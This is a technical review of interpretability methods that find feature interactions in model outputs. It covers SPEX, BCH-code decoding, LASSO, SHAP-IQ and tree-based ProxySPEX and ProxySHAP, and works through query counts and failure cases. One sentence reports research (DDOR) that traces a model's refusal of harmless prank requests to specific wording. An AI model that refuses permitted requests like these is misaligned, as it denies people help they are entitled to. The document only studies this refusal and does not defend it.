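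Adaptive search also requires that the coefficients in a bin not cancel, because it drops any bin whose sum is zero. Ordinary text can violate this condition. In the earlier sentence "It is not true that the film is not good", each "not" has a Möbius coefficient of −2 and the pair has +4, so the three coefficients sum to zero. If one pool contains both words, the search treats both as irrelevant. Erginbas and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can do without this condition.

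They also assume exact answers and leave noise to future work. With a real network almost no sum is exactly zero, so the experimenter would have to choose a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the search wastes queries on empty bins, and if it is too high, the search loses every interaction in the bins it drops. Each later step also subtracts the coefficients found so far, along with any errors in them.

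Erginbas and colleagues tested the algorithms on hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. They reconstructed nine digital circuits with up to 3,719 components and 3,611 wires, and nine metabolic networks in which a single reaction could involve up to 331 compounds. Every coefficient was +1 and every answer was exact, so the results don't show how the algorithms would perform on a language model.

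#### Why not use random masks?

Erginbas and colleagues also give a reason for using designed masks. Suppose a random mask keeps each feature with probability p, and one interaction has four features while another has the same four plus a fifth. Only a mask that keeps the first four features and removes the fifth can distinguish the two interactions. The usual guarantees of compressed sensing require the columns for the two interactions to be nearly uncorrelated, which limits p to at most about 0.17. At that value, only about one mask in 1,400 distinguishes them. Raising p to 0.5 increases this to one in 32, but the columns are then too correlated for the guarantees to apply.

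This argument concerns guarantees for exact recovery in the Möbius transform. Regression on random masks can still predict outputs well, because confusing two interactions that are nearly always active together reduces accuracy only slightly.

### Related searches

Other researchers have used pooled or adaptive tests for narrower goals. Programmers use delta debugging to shrink an input that triggers a bug. Applied to a prompt, it looks for a small part that still produces a given outcome. It splits the prompt in half and tests each half alone. If one half still produces the outcome, the search continues inside it. If neither does, the method tries deleting each part in turn, then moves on to smaller parts. It stops when deleting any single remaining part would change the outcome.

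*DDOR* (2026) applies this to harmless requests that a model refuses. In one example, a model refused to suggest harmless pranks, and the search traced the refusal to wording about creating convincing hoaxes. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses the same procedure to shorten the worked examples in a prompt for translating students' questions into logical expressions.

Delta debugging doesn't require interactions to be small. If a prompt asks for the sum of 20 numbers, delta debugging can find that all 20 are necessary. But it returns only one sufficient set. If two sentences state the same fact, it deletes one, and the result doesn't show that there was a second copy. It also uses only yes-or-no answers, which contain much less information than a number. According to earlier work that Erginbas and colleagues review, the number of yes-or-no queries needed to find all the interactions can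 grow exponentially with the interactions' order.

Two other methods use masks chosen in advance. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) switches off random groups of attention heads to find the few that a task depends on. It needs about k log(N/k) measurements to find k important heads among N, but it assumes that their effects roughly add up, so it can't identify interactions. *CUBE* (2025) estimates pairwise interactions with a balanced set of masks that cancels the effects of single features and all other odd-order interactions. Interactions among four features can still contaminate the estimates, so a large pair score needs a direct test on the four masks that keep or remove each combination of the two features.

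## Decoding interactions with error-correcting codes

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) also sorts coefficients into bins and peels them off, but it searches for Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients. Masks change the signs of Fourier coefficients instead of switching them off, so Kang and colleagues replaced the group-testing decoder with an error-correcting code, which can recover a message after noise has changed some of its bits. In SPEX, the message is the list of features in an interaction, and each bit records whether a sign changed.

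### Sorting coefficients by odd and even

The experimenter draws b random pools, and each feature joins each pool with probability 1/2. Every subset of the pools defines a mask, which keeps the features that belong to an odd number of pools in the subset (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule). This gives 2^b masks, including the empty subset's mask, which keeps no features.

Take seven features and two pools, A = {2, 5, 7} and B = {4, 6, 7}. Suppose f has three non-zero Fourier coefficients: +1 for feature 5, +0.4 for feature 6, and −0.6 for the pair {5, 6}.

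| Pools used | Features kept | f |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 |
| A | 2, 5, 7 | −1 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 0 |
| B | 4, 6, 7 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| A and B | 2, 4, 5, 6 | −1 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −2 |

The Fourier transform of these four outputs gives four bins. A coefficient's bin depends on whether each pool contains an odd or an even number of its features. The value of the bin "odd in A, even in B" is the average of the outputs after reversing the sign of each one whose mask used A: (0.8 − 0 + 1.2 + 2)/4 = 1. This is the coefficient of feature 5, which is in A but not in B. The corresponding averages are 0.4 for "even in A, odd in B", which holds feature 6; −0.6 for "odd in both", which holds the pair; and 0 for "even in both".

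Sorting by parity solves the problem that nested sets caused for the Sparse Möbius Transform. A pool separates "never fails" from "never fails impress" whenever it contains "impress", which happens half the time. With eight pools, the two sets share a bin with probability 1/256, or 0.4%, compared with 44% under the earlier scheme. The probability is the same for any two different sets.

Collisions come in groups. If "never" and "fails" share a bin, so do "never impress" and "fails impress". The eight coefficients of a three-way AND therefore either all have separate bins or each share a bin with at least one other. The probability of sharing is about 2.7% in one split, and SPEX makes three independent splits, so this seldom matters.

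Noise is also much less of a problem. With eight pools, each bin's sum is an average over 256 outputs, so an independent error of 0.05 in each output becomes an error of about 0.003 in the bin. In the Möbius version, the same errors grew to between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Reading the features from the signs

The experimenter can't tell from a bin's sum which set is inside, so they repeat the split with every mask shifted by a fixed group of features. Within that group, the shifted mask removes the features the original kept and keeps those the original removed. For example, shifting a mask that keeps {2, 5, 7} by the group {4, 5, 6, 7} gives one that keeps {2, 4, 6}. All the coefficients stay in the same bins, but a coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the features in its set.

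Shifting by one feature at a time would identify any set but would take n shifts. With a Hamming code, three shifts are enough for seven features if each interaction is a single feature. Each feature has a binary number from 001 to 111. The first shift uses the features whose first digit is 1, which are 4, 5, 6 and 7. The second uses 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third uses 1, 3, 5 and 7. If a minus means 1 and a plus means 0, the sign changes give the feature's number. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so its signs are −, +, −.

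| Bin | No shift | First shift | Second shift | Third shift | Signs | Decoded as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| odd in A only | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −, +, − | 5 |
| odd in B only | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −, −, + | 6 |
| odd in both | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +, −, − | 3 (wrong) |

The last row is the pair {5, 6}. The first shift contains both features, so the sign changes twice and is unchanged overall. The second shift contains only feature 6, and the third only feature 5. The result is 011, the number of feature 3, which has no effect on this function.

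A better decoder couldn't fix this, because three signs have only eight patterns, and the empty set and the seven single features use all of them. Adding the 21 pairs makes 29 sets, which take at least five shifts to tell apart. A code's correcting capacity, t, is the number of features it can identify together. The Hamming code has t = 1, but finding interactions of up to five features requires a t of at least 5.

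A simple check would have caught the mistake in this example. Feature 3 is in neither pool, so it can't be in the bin "odd in both". SPEX checks every set it decodes this way and discards any that fail, though the check doesn't recover the correct set. With eight pools, a wrong set passes by chance only once in 256 times.

### Allowing for wrong signs

In a real network, each bin also contains many weak coefficients, which can flip the sign of a reading. If the second reading flipped, the decoder would return feature 7 (−, −, −) instead of feature 5 (−, +, −).

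An error behaves like an extra feature that changes exactly one sign. In the Hamming design, features 1, 2 and 4 also change one sign each, so the decoder can't distinguish them from errors. SPEX reserves all one-sign patterns for errors. In the Hamming design, this would leave patterns for only four features: 3, 5, 6 and 7.

To get a larger t, Kang and colleagues use BCH codes, which were once the leading error-correcting codes in digital communication. The patterns in a BCH code are far enough apart that every combination of up to t features and errors has a pattern of its own. Kang and colleagues prove that the decoder therefore finds the right set whenever

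number of features in the set + number of wrong signs ≤ t.

With t = 5, the decoder can identify a single feature despite four wrong signs, a pair despite three, and a set of five only if every sign is right. It is not guaranteed to recover a set of six.

The simplest way to decode a bin is hard decoding:

1. Divide each shifted reading by the unshifted reading of the same bin.
2. Write 1 if the ratio is negative and 0 if it is positive.
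3. Give this string of digits to the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, a standard decoder for BCH codes. It constructs a polynomial from the string, and the polynomial's roots give the positions of the features and the errors.

The third step is what makes the search fast, since the decoder calculates the set directly and never goes through a list of candidates.

Hard decoding wastes information because it treats a ratio of −0.05 the same as a ratio of −1. Soft decoding uses the size of the ratio as a measure of confidence. Kang and colleagues chose a simple version, the Chase decoder, which tries the most plausible string first and then strings with the least certain digits changed, until one decodes. This can recover a set even when the hard-decoded string has more than t errors. Each additional doubtful digit doubles the number of strings to try, and they note that faster soft decoders with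 similar performance exist. In the open-source library shapiq, SPEX defaults to soft decoding, t = 5 and a maximum order of two, so users looking for larger interactions have to raise the maximum order.

Random strings seldom decode to a valid pattern. For 100 features, SPEX uses 40 shifts, and only about one in 2,500 of the 2^40 possible strings is close enough to a valid pattern to decode. Roughly one random string in 650,000 also passes the check on the bin, although soft decoding makes several attempts per bin, which raises the risk of accepting a random string.

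### Checking, subtracting and repeating

SPEX also computes the correlation between a decoded set's pattern of signs and the readings in the bin, and accepts the set only if the correlation exceeds 0.9. If this is an ordinary correlation, the coefficient must be about twice as large as the noise in its bin, counting all the weak coefficients as part of the noise.

At exactly that strength, normally distributed noise would give each reading a 2% chance of having the wrong sign. The table shows how often hard decoding would then succeed with 40 shifts and t = 5, if the unshifted reading has the right sign.

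| Features in the set | Wrong signs allowed | Chance of decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | over 99% |
| 2 | 3 | 99% |
| 3 | 2 | 96% |
| 4 | 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 0 | 46% |

Soft decoding would improve the last rows. Still, setting t = 5 doesn't guarantee that SPEX finds sets of five as reliably as pairs. Someone who cares about sets of five should choose a larger t, which requires extra shifts.

SPEX puts these steps together in a loop that coding theorists call message passing:

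1. Try to decode every bin in all three splits.
2. For each accepted set, estimate its coefficient from each bin that produced it, by undoing the signs and averaging the readings.
3. Average these estimates and add the result to the running total for that set.
4. Subtract the set's contribution, with the appropriate signs, from its bin in every split.
5. Try the changed bins again, and stop when no bin yields an acceptable set.

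The loop can correct a slightly wrong early estimate because a set can come up again in a later round. The pseudocode in *SPEX* adds the estimates in step 3, while the text averages them. Adding would count a coefficient up to three times.

#### Bins with several large coefficients

Suppose the pools put features 5 and 6 in the same bin, with coefficients of 1 and 0.4. The unshifted reading is 1.4, and the three shifted readings are −1.4, 0.6 and −0.6. The signs are still −, +, − because the larger coefficient determines all three. The correlation is 0.93, so SPEX accepts feature 5 and estimates its coefficient as (1.4 + 1.4 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 1. Subtracting it leaves 0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and 0.4, which decodes as feature 6. The Möbius decoder could not have resolved this bin until another split separated the two features.

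If the second coefficient were 0.5, the signs would still be right, but the correlation would fall to 0.89 and SPEX would reject the set. If both coefficients were 1, the readings would be 2, −2, 0 and 0, and two of the three signs would be unreadable. Such ties can easily occur because all the Fourier coefficients of an AND have the same size. A tied bin stays unresolved unless another split isolates one of the two coefficients.

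Three coefficients in one bin are harder still to decode. If they are 1, 0.6 and 0.6, the two smaller ones outweigh the largest whenever both enter with the opposite sign to it. This happens in about a quarter of the shifts, so about ten of the 40 signs are wrong, far more than the code can correct.

#### The surrogate

When the loop ends, the recovered coefficients form the surrogate, and the experimenter can convert them into Möbius, Shapley or Banzhaf scores. Converting at the end is safer than searching for Möbius coefficients from the start, because by then the decoder has removed most of the noise that the conversion would amplify.

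### The number of queries

Kang and colleagues used C = 3 splits, b = 8 pools and t = 5 in their experiments. They give the number of queries as roughly

C × 2^b × t × log₂(n),

which is 3 × 256 × 5 × 6.64 ≈ 25,500 for 100 features. Butler and colleagues, most of whom also worked on SPEX, put the figure at about 20,000. The count that Kang and colleagues report for their own experiments is 31,488.

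The formula gives too low a count because BCH codes come in fixed lengths of 2^m − 1, and one code has to cover both the features and the shifts. With t = 5, the code of length 127 has 35 shifts and room for 92 features. A model with 93 features needs the code of length 255, which has 40 shifts and room for 215 features. The exact count is C × 2^b × (shifts + 1), where the 1 is the unshifted split.

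| Features | Shifts | Queries (b = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 12–36 | 27 | 21,504 |
| 37–92 | 35 | 27,648 |
| 93–215 | 40 | 31,488 |
| 216–466 | 45 | 35,328 |
| 467–973 | 50 | 39,168 |
| 974–1,992 | 55 | 43,008 |

Merging two sentences in a 93-sentence text would save 3,840 queries. More importantly, a text of 1,000 words takes only 37% more queries than a text of 100. SPEX makes no sense for very short inputs, because with 14 features or fewer there are at most 16,384 masks, and the experimenter can query all of them and compute the exact transform.

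At ten queries a second, 31,488 queries take 52 minutes. SPEX fixes its masks in advance, so an experimenter with enough hardware can run all the queries in parallel.

Using fewer pools takes less computation but recovers less, as the table shows for 100 features. The fourth column gives the largest number of equally strong coefficients that three splits can separate when there is no noise, according to a theorem in *SPRIGHT* by Li, Bradley and colleagues (2015), who developed the transform from which SPEX derives. The last column gives the share of the variance of f that a single coefficient must explain to pass the 0.9 threshold, assuming that weak coefficients make up 30% of the variance.

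| Pools (b) | Bins per split | Queries | Coefficients separable | Smallest share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1,968 | 40 | 8% |
| 6 | 64 | 7,872 | 160 | 2% |
| 8 | 256 | 31,488 | 630 | 0.5% |

An experimenter can start with four pools and add more later. The larger design includes the old masks as long as the first pools and the shifts stay the same, so all the earlier queries can be reused.

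### The computing time

Besides making the queries, SPEX has to decode the bins, which Kang and colleagues say takes Õ(sdn) steps. Here s is the number of large coefficients, d is the largest order, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. The number of bins has to grow in proportion to s, and t in proportion to d. Decoding one bin takes about n × t × log(n) steps, mostly to compute the sign pattern of the decoded set. Multiplying the number of bins by the steps per bin gives s × d × n × log(n).

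With 1,000 features and 100 coefficients of order up to five, decoding takes about 5 million steps, times a constant. There are about 8.3 trillion sets of up to five features, so even listing the candidates would take over a million times as long. For a large language model, the queries take much longer than the decoding.

### Where SPEX fails

When there are too many large coefficients for the number of bins, nearly every bin contains several of them, so the loop has nothing to start from. The surrogate is then almost empty instead of slightly worse. In *Efficiently Computing Sparse Fourier Transforms of q-ary Functions*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2023) simulated a related algorithm and saw a similarly sharp change from successful recovery to failure as they increased the noise. Functions with fewer coefficients could be recovered at higher noise levels.

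A second problem is that weak coefficients add up. SPEX recovered an average of 150 coefficients for film reviews of 32 to 63 words, but 82 for reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words. Faithfulness also fell, which suggests that SPEX was missing more combinations in the longer reviews, though those reviews might also depend on fewer of them.

High-order interactions are the hardest to detect, because an AND of t features spreads its effect over 2^t Fourier coefficients. Under the assumptions of the last table, an AND of two features passes the threshold at b = 8 if its effect is at least 0.28 standard deviations of f, while an AND of five features needs an effect of at least 2.3.

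Each mask also keeps only about half of the features, chosen at random. With 100 features, hardly any of the 31,488 masks keep more than about 70, and the full prompt is almost certainly not among them. The surrogate's prediction for the full prompt is therefore an extrapolation, and the experimenter should compare it with the actual output.

SPEX can be useless when the mask budget is small. Butler and colleagues gave several methods the same number of masks and found that SPEX was competitive with LASSO, a regression with one score per feature, only at the larger budgets. For 100 features, their largest budget of 8·n·log₂(n) is about 5,300 masks. With three splits and t = 5, that allows only five pools per split, which give 32 bins. Kang and colleagues themselves suggest ordinary regression over all the candidate sets when n and the order are small, and say a more refined version of SPEX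 would choose between the two approaches.

### Earlier transforms and the missing theorem

*A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) had already combined aliasing with peeling. The Walsh–Hadamard transform is another name for the Fourier transform used here. The paper's algorithm treats each bin as a parity check on the unknown coefficients and solves the checks one by one, but it assumes exact outputs. Li and colleagues made the method robust to noise and proved that this increases the number of queries by only a constant factor. SPEX takes its three splits from their analysis.

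Their guarantee depends on conditions that language models don't meet. It assumes that the sets are drawn at random from all 2^n subsets, as in the first recovery theorem for the Sparse Möbius Transform. The main proof also assumes that all the coefficients have the same size and that the noise is random and independent for each query. Kang and colleagues report that the original algorithm failed on every problem they tried.

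Low-order sets need a different choice of masks. For these, Amrollahi and colleagues (2019) used random pools like those in SPEX. According to *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (2020), their algorithm needs O(kd log n) queries for k coefficients of order up to d. This rises by a factor of log(d log n) if f is only approximately sparse. The same paper notes that an earlier compressed-sensing method, which requires a list of candidate sets in advance, seems to need fewer queries in practice. This agrees with what Butler and colleagues found for small budgets.

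In 2023, Erginbas and colleagues proposed using BCH codes for the shifts. They proved that such a code can identify any set of up to t features from a noiseless singleton, and combining the code with random pools worked well in their simulations. They could not prove that the whole algorithm works, because the bins of low-order sets are not independent. The grouped collisions of a three-way AND are an example.

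*SPEX* doesn't fill the gap, because Kang and colleagues leave the theory to future work. They don't prove how many queries SPEX needs or how likely it is to find all the large coefficients. Their proof about t covers only the decoding of one bin, not how many bins will have few enough wrong signs. The case for SPEX therefore depends on experiments.

### Features with more than two states

SPEX either keeps or removes each feature, but some inputs have more than two options. Each position in a DNA sequence can hold one of four letters, and each position in a protein one of 20 amino acids. One workaround replaces each position with a yes-or-no feature for every possible letter. Erginbas and colleagues point out that this makes the input q times as long, where q is the number of letters. The workaround also doesn't suit XOR masks, because most combinations of yes and no, such as all "no", don't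 correspond to any sequence.

Their algorithm, q-SFT, works with the letters directly. A shift moves the letter at each chosen position forward in the alphabet by some number of letters, wrapping around at the end. This rotates each coefficient by a multiple of 360/q degrees, and the rotations identify the set. With q = 2, a coefficient either stays the same or rotates by 180 degrees, which is the change of sign in SPEX.

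Erginbas and colleagues used q-SFT to approximate a program that calculates the folding energy of RNA. For sequences of 18 letters, they needed about 7 million queries, or 0.01% of all possible sequences, to bring the relative squared error below 0.1. That many queries is feasible for a fast program but not for a large language model. The coded shifts are also unavailable for many natural alphabets, because the proof for BCH codes requires q to be prime, which excludes the alphabets of RNA (q = 4) and proteins (q = 20).

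*Efficient Algorithm for Sparse Fourier Transform of Generalized q-ary Functions* (Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh, 2025) introduces GFast, an algorithm that lets each feature have its own number of states. In one protein problem, only some amino acids matter at each of 12 positions. There are 8.9 trillion combinations if every position has as many states as the most variable one, but 86 billion if only the relevant states are counted. On networks that predict heart disease and protein fluorescence, GFast needed up to 13 times fewer queries than the version that gives every feature the same number of states. The theorems for both algorithms again assume that the large coefficients belong to randomly chosen sets.

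The same approach could be useful for prompts. An experimenter could give each phrase several alternative wordings and look for interactions among the wordings, without putting placeholders in the text.

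## Fitting regressions and tree models to random masks

SPEX and the Sparse Möbius Transform work only with specially designed masks, and SPEX needs about 31,000 of them for 100 features. Regression works with any masks, so the experimenter can query the network on random ones and fit a formula to the outputs. A few thousand queries may be enough. The difficulty is deciding which sets of features to include in the formula.

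### Listing every candidate set

When an input has slightly too many features to query every mask, the experimenter can pick a maximum order and fit a regression with one term for each set of features up to that size. With 20 features and a maximum order of two, the regression has 211 terms: a constant, 20 single features and 190 pairs.

Parity functions make good regression terms because they are nearly uncorrelated over a random sample of masks. The estimate of each Fourier coefficient is therefore close to the average, over the queried masks, of the network's output multiplied by the corresponding parity function.

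Ordinary regression needs at least as many masks as terms, but LASSO can work with fewer if most coefficients are zero. It minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. When the terms are uncorrelated, this moves each estimate towards zero by λ and removes any estimate within λ of zero. With λ = 0.1, the coefficients of −0.25, −0.25 and +0.75 for "never", "fails" and the pair become −0.15, −0.15 and +0.65. Refitting the remaining terms without the penalty reverses the shrinkage. The usual way to choose λ is five-fold cross-validation, which fits the formula on four-fifths of the masks, measures the error on the other fifth, and repeats this for each fifth.

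The number of terms grows quickly with the maximum order:

| Features | Up to pairs | Up to trios | Up to sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 211 | 1,351 | 21,700 |
| 50 | 1,276 | 20,876 | 2,369,936 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 166,751 | 79,375,496 |
| 300 | 45,151 | 4,500,251 | 19.9 billion |

A longer list of candidate sets does little statistical harm. If f has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 5,300 masks, the estimated coefficient of a set with no effect is typically off by 0.014. The largest such error is about 0.05 among 5,051 sets and about 0.08 among 79 million.

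The main obstacle is computation. For 5,300 masks and all sets of up to five features out of 100, the table of parities has 4.2 × 10^11 entries. The table takes up 53 gigabytes at one bit per entry, and a LASSO program has to read it many times.

A list of terms that stops at pairs can still capture much of the variance from a larger interaction. An AND of three features has seven non-constant Fourier coefficients of equal size, and six of them belong to single features and pairs, so the list captures 86% of the variance. For an AND of five features, it captures 48%. But the formula would show a cluster of pairs, and readers couldn't tell from it that the features act as a trio or a set of five.

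### SHAP-IQ

SHAP-IQ also needs a list of sets, but it computes each score as a weighted average instead of solving for all the scores together. Fumagalli and colleagues showed that any weighted sum of discrete derivatives can be rearranged into a weighted sum over masks, where each mask's weight depends only on how many features it keeps and how many of those belong to T. One query therefore contributes to every score on the list.

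When masks keep each feature with probability 1/2, the Banzhaf interaction of a pair is the average of the output times a weight. The weight is +4 if the mask keeps both features or neither, and −4 if it keeps exactly one. On the table for "never" and "fails", this gives (0 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3.

An earlier method, permutation sampling, puts the features in random order and measures the Shapley interaction only between neighbours in that order. With 14 words, one order takes 28 queries and updates the estimates for 13 of the 91 pairs, whereas SHAP-IQ updates all 91 with every query.

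Fumagalli and colleagues prove that SHAP-IQ is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average, for any f, sparse or not. Individual estimates can still be noisy. In the Banzhaf example, the standard error for a pair is 4 × (root-mean-square of f)/√(number of masks). If the root-mean-square is 1, 5,300 masks give a standard error of 0.055. For a set of five, the multiplier is 32 instead of 4, and the standard error is 0.44.

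Adding 10 to every output would make these errors about ten times larger, even though a constant has no effect on interactions. SHAP-IQ reduces this problem by first subtracting the output for the empty mask. Subtracting a good prediction of each output would help more, and ProxySHAP uses the same average in this way.

### KernelSHAP-IQ

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, estimates Shapley values by regression. It fits a formula with one score per feature, weighting a mask that keeps s of the n features by 1/C(n−2, s−1), and requires an exact match on the full and empty masks. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, extend this to Shapley interactions, one order at a time:

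1. Query a sample of masks.
2. Fit the Shapley values and subtract the formula's predictions from the outputs.
3. Fit the pair scores to what remains. A pair contributes −1/2 times its score to masks that keep exactly one of its features, and nothing to other masks.
4. Subtract the pairs' contributions and continue with trios if needed.

For "never" and "fails", the Shapley values are both +0.5, so the first formula predicts 0 for neither word, 0.5 for either word alone and 1 for both. The true outputs are 0 for neither word, −1 for either word alone and +1 for both. The true output minus the prediction is therefore −1.5 for either word alone and 0 for neither or both, and a pair score of +3 accounts for these differences exactly.

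Adding a higher order doesn't change the Shapley interactions of lower orders, whereas Faith-Shap scores depend on the maximum order. The researchers prove that the procedure converges to the correct scores for single features and pairs. For sets of three or more, they rely on a conjecture that they checked numerically. They warn that errors in the early steps carry over into later ones.

At each order, the regression has one unknown per set of features. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle if there are enough masks. The 161,700 trios would require a matrix with 26 billion entries, which would take up about 209 gigabytes.

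Butler and colleagues say that the SHAP-IQ approach doesn't scale past about 20 features. This seems too pessimistic for pairs, since the tests of KernelSHAP-IQ included artificial functions with 40 features. It is fair for sets of five, because 50 features give over two million possible sets.

### ProxySPEX

One way to shorten the list of candidate interactions is to consider a large set of features only when some of its subsets already matter. Butler and colleagues do this in ProxySPEX by fitting decision trees, which add features one at a time.

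A decision tree predicts f by repeatedly splitting the masks according to whether they keep a particular feature. The fitting program tries every feature for the first split and chooses the one that most reduces the squared error, then repeats this separately for the masks on each side. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees. It scales down the first tree's predictions, subtracts them from the outputs, fits the next tree to the remaining errors, and so on.

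ProxySPEX has five steps:

1. Query random masks.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, using five-fold cross-validation to choose the settings. Butler and colleagues tried 500, 1,000 and 5,000 trees with a maximum depth of three, five or no limit.
3. Convert each tree into Fourier coefficients and add up the coefficients for each set.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients, of which about 200 were enough on the inputs they examined.
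5. Refit these coefficients by regression on the same masks, and use the new values if they have a lower cross-validation error.

#### The number of queries

For 100 features, the budget of α·n·log₂(n) masks is 2 × 100 × 6.64 ≈ 1,330 queries with α = 2 and about 5,300 with α = 8. At ten queries a second, these take about two and nine minutes respectively, compared with 52 minutes for SPEX.

| Features | ProxySPEX, α = 2 | ProxySPEX, α = 8 | SPEX, eight pools |
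|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,329 | 5,315 | 31,488 |
| 300 | 4,937 | 19,749 | 35,328 |
| 1,000 | 19,932 | 79,726 | 43,008 |

The saving shrinks as the input gets longer, and with α = 8 it disappears before 1,000 features. This comparison is a little unfair to ProxySPEX, because its budget allows for more large coefficients as n grows, while the SPEX column keeps the number of bins fixed.

#### Extracting Fourier coefficients from a tree

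The conversion comes from earlier work on decision trees. ProxySPEX uses the version in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025), which works from the leaves up to the root.

A leaf has a single coefficient, its own value, which belongs to the empty set. At a split on feature i, call the branch for masks that remove i "left" and the branch for masks that keep it "right". For every set T in either branch:

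- the new coefficient of T is (left + right)/2;
- the new coefficient of T together with i is (left − right)/2.

If a set is missing from a branch, its coefficient there is 0.

A tree can represent the AND of features 1 and 2, which is 1 if the mask keeps both and 0 otherwise. The tree first splits on feature 1. If the mask removes feature 1, the tree ends in a leaf with value 0. If the mask keeps it, the tree splits on feature 2 and ends in a leaf with value 1 if feature 2 is kept and 0 if it is removed.

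| Part of the tree | Empty set | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split on feature 2 | (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 | – | (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2 | – |
| Left branch of the first split | 0 | – | – | – |
| Whole tree | (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4 | (0 − 1/2)/2 = −1/4 | (0 − 1/2)/2 = −1/4 | (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4 |

We can check the result with two masks. If the mask keeps both features, the parity of each single feature is −1 and the parity of the pair is +1, so f = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. If the mask keeps only feature 1, f = 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.

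A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, and each leaf contributes to at most 2^d sets, so each tree has at most 4^d coefficients. That is 64 for depth three and 1,024 for depth five. Depth also limits the order of the interactions, because no set can have more features than the longest path. Trees of depth three therefore can't represent an interaction of five features, however many trees there are.

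#### Cutting and refitting

The refit can correct coefficients that the trees underestimated, but it can't restore a set that the cut removed. Cutting coefficients by size harms large ANDs most, because their many coefficients are all the same size and small fitting errors can put some above the threshold and others below it. Converting the remaining coefficients to Möbius scores would then give misleading results.

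Refitting 200 coefficients also adds error. With 1,329 masks, this error is about 18% of the variance that the formula leaves unexplained, and with 5,315 masks it is about 4%. These figures assume that the experimenter chose the 200 sets in advance. ProxySPEX chooses them using the same masks, so its fit on those masks will overstate its accuracy on new ones.

#### Where trees fail

A tree finds a pair easily when at least one of the two features has an effect by itself. In "It is not true that the film is not good", neither "not" has an effect by itself. The average output is 0 whether a mask keeps or removes the first "not", so splitting on it doesn't reduce the error. The tree might still split on it by chance, and the next split would then reveal the interaction. A five-way parity would need four such chance splits in a row.

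Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with artificial functions made of ten random five-feature parities, on which boosted trees did poorly. Listing all the pairs or using SPEX is a better choice when such patterns are expected, since neither depends on hierarchy.

#### Searching the surrogate

Butler and colleagues also use the surrogate to find the r features whose deletion changes its prediction most. They convert the surrogate to Möbius form, replace each product of features with a binary variable, and pass the result to an integer programming solver.

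Suppose the features are Shapley's two gloves, worth 1 as a pair and nothing separately, and an unrelated item that adds 0.6. A formula with one score per item gives each glove 0.5, so someone using it to find the single deletion that lowers the total most would choose the unrelated item, which lowers it by 0.6. A formula that includes the interaction between the gloves shows that deleting either glove lowers the total by 1.

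### ProxySHAP

Thies and colleagues' method, ProxySHAP, also fits boosted trees. Unlike ProxySPEX, it computes interaction scores directly from the leaves, without Fourier coefficients, and can correct those scores for the trees' errors.

#### Reading scores from the leaves

Each leaf applies to masks that keep certain features and remove others. Its contribution to the score of T is its value times a weight. The weight is zero unless all of T's features are on the path to the leaf. For the Banzhaf interaction, it is otherwise

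(−1)^u / 2^(p−t),

where p is the number of features on the path, t is the number in T, and u is the number of T's features that the path removes. For the Shapley interaction, it is

(−1)^u / ((a + b + 1) × C(a + b, a)),

where a and b are the numbers of other features on the path that the mask keeps and removes.

A tree that reproduces the outputs for "never" and "fails" has four leaves:

| Leaf | Value | Contribution to the pair's score | Contribution to the Shapley value of "never" |
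|---|---|---|---|
| keeps neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| keeps "never", removes "fails" | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| keeps "fails", removes "never" | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| keeps both | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Total | | +3 | +0.5 |

Both totals match the earlier results. Similar formulas exist for Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf.

Computing one score takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. A tree of depth ten has at most 1,024 leaves with 45 pairs on each path, so computing all its pair scores requires at most 46,080 contributions. The same tree could have over a million Fourier coefficients. This makes deeper trees practical and removes the need to discard small coefficients.

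This reduces computing time but not the number of queries. ProxySHAP also returns scores instead of a short formula, so the experimenter must keep the trees to predict outputs for new masks.

#### Correcting the trees' errors

All the interaction indices here are linear, so

score for the network = score for the trees + score for the errors,

where the errors are the differences between the network's outputs and the trees' predictions. Thies and colleagues estimate the last term with the weighted average from SHAP-IQ.

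The errors are usually smaller than the outputs, so this average is less noisy. In the earlier Banzhaf example, 5,300 masks gave a standard error of 0.055 for a pair. If the trees explain 80% of the variance of f, the standard error falls to about 0.025, so the correction is worthwhile if the trees' estimate for the pair is off by 0.1. For a set of five, the standard error is still about 0.2, so correcting an error of that size would probably make the estimate worse.

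Thies and colleagues prove a bound on this noise for Shapley interactions, assuming that the experimenter draws masks so that every number of kept features is equally likely. For order k from 2 upward, the variance of the estimate is at most proportional to

n^(k−1) / (number of queries),

multiplied by the square of the largest value being averaged. For single features, log n replaces n^(k−1). With 100 features and 5,300 queries, the ratio is 0.02 for pairs and 1.9 for trios. They also show that the variance really does grow this fast for some functions.

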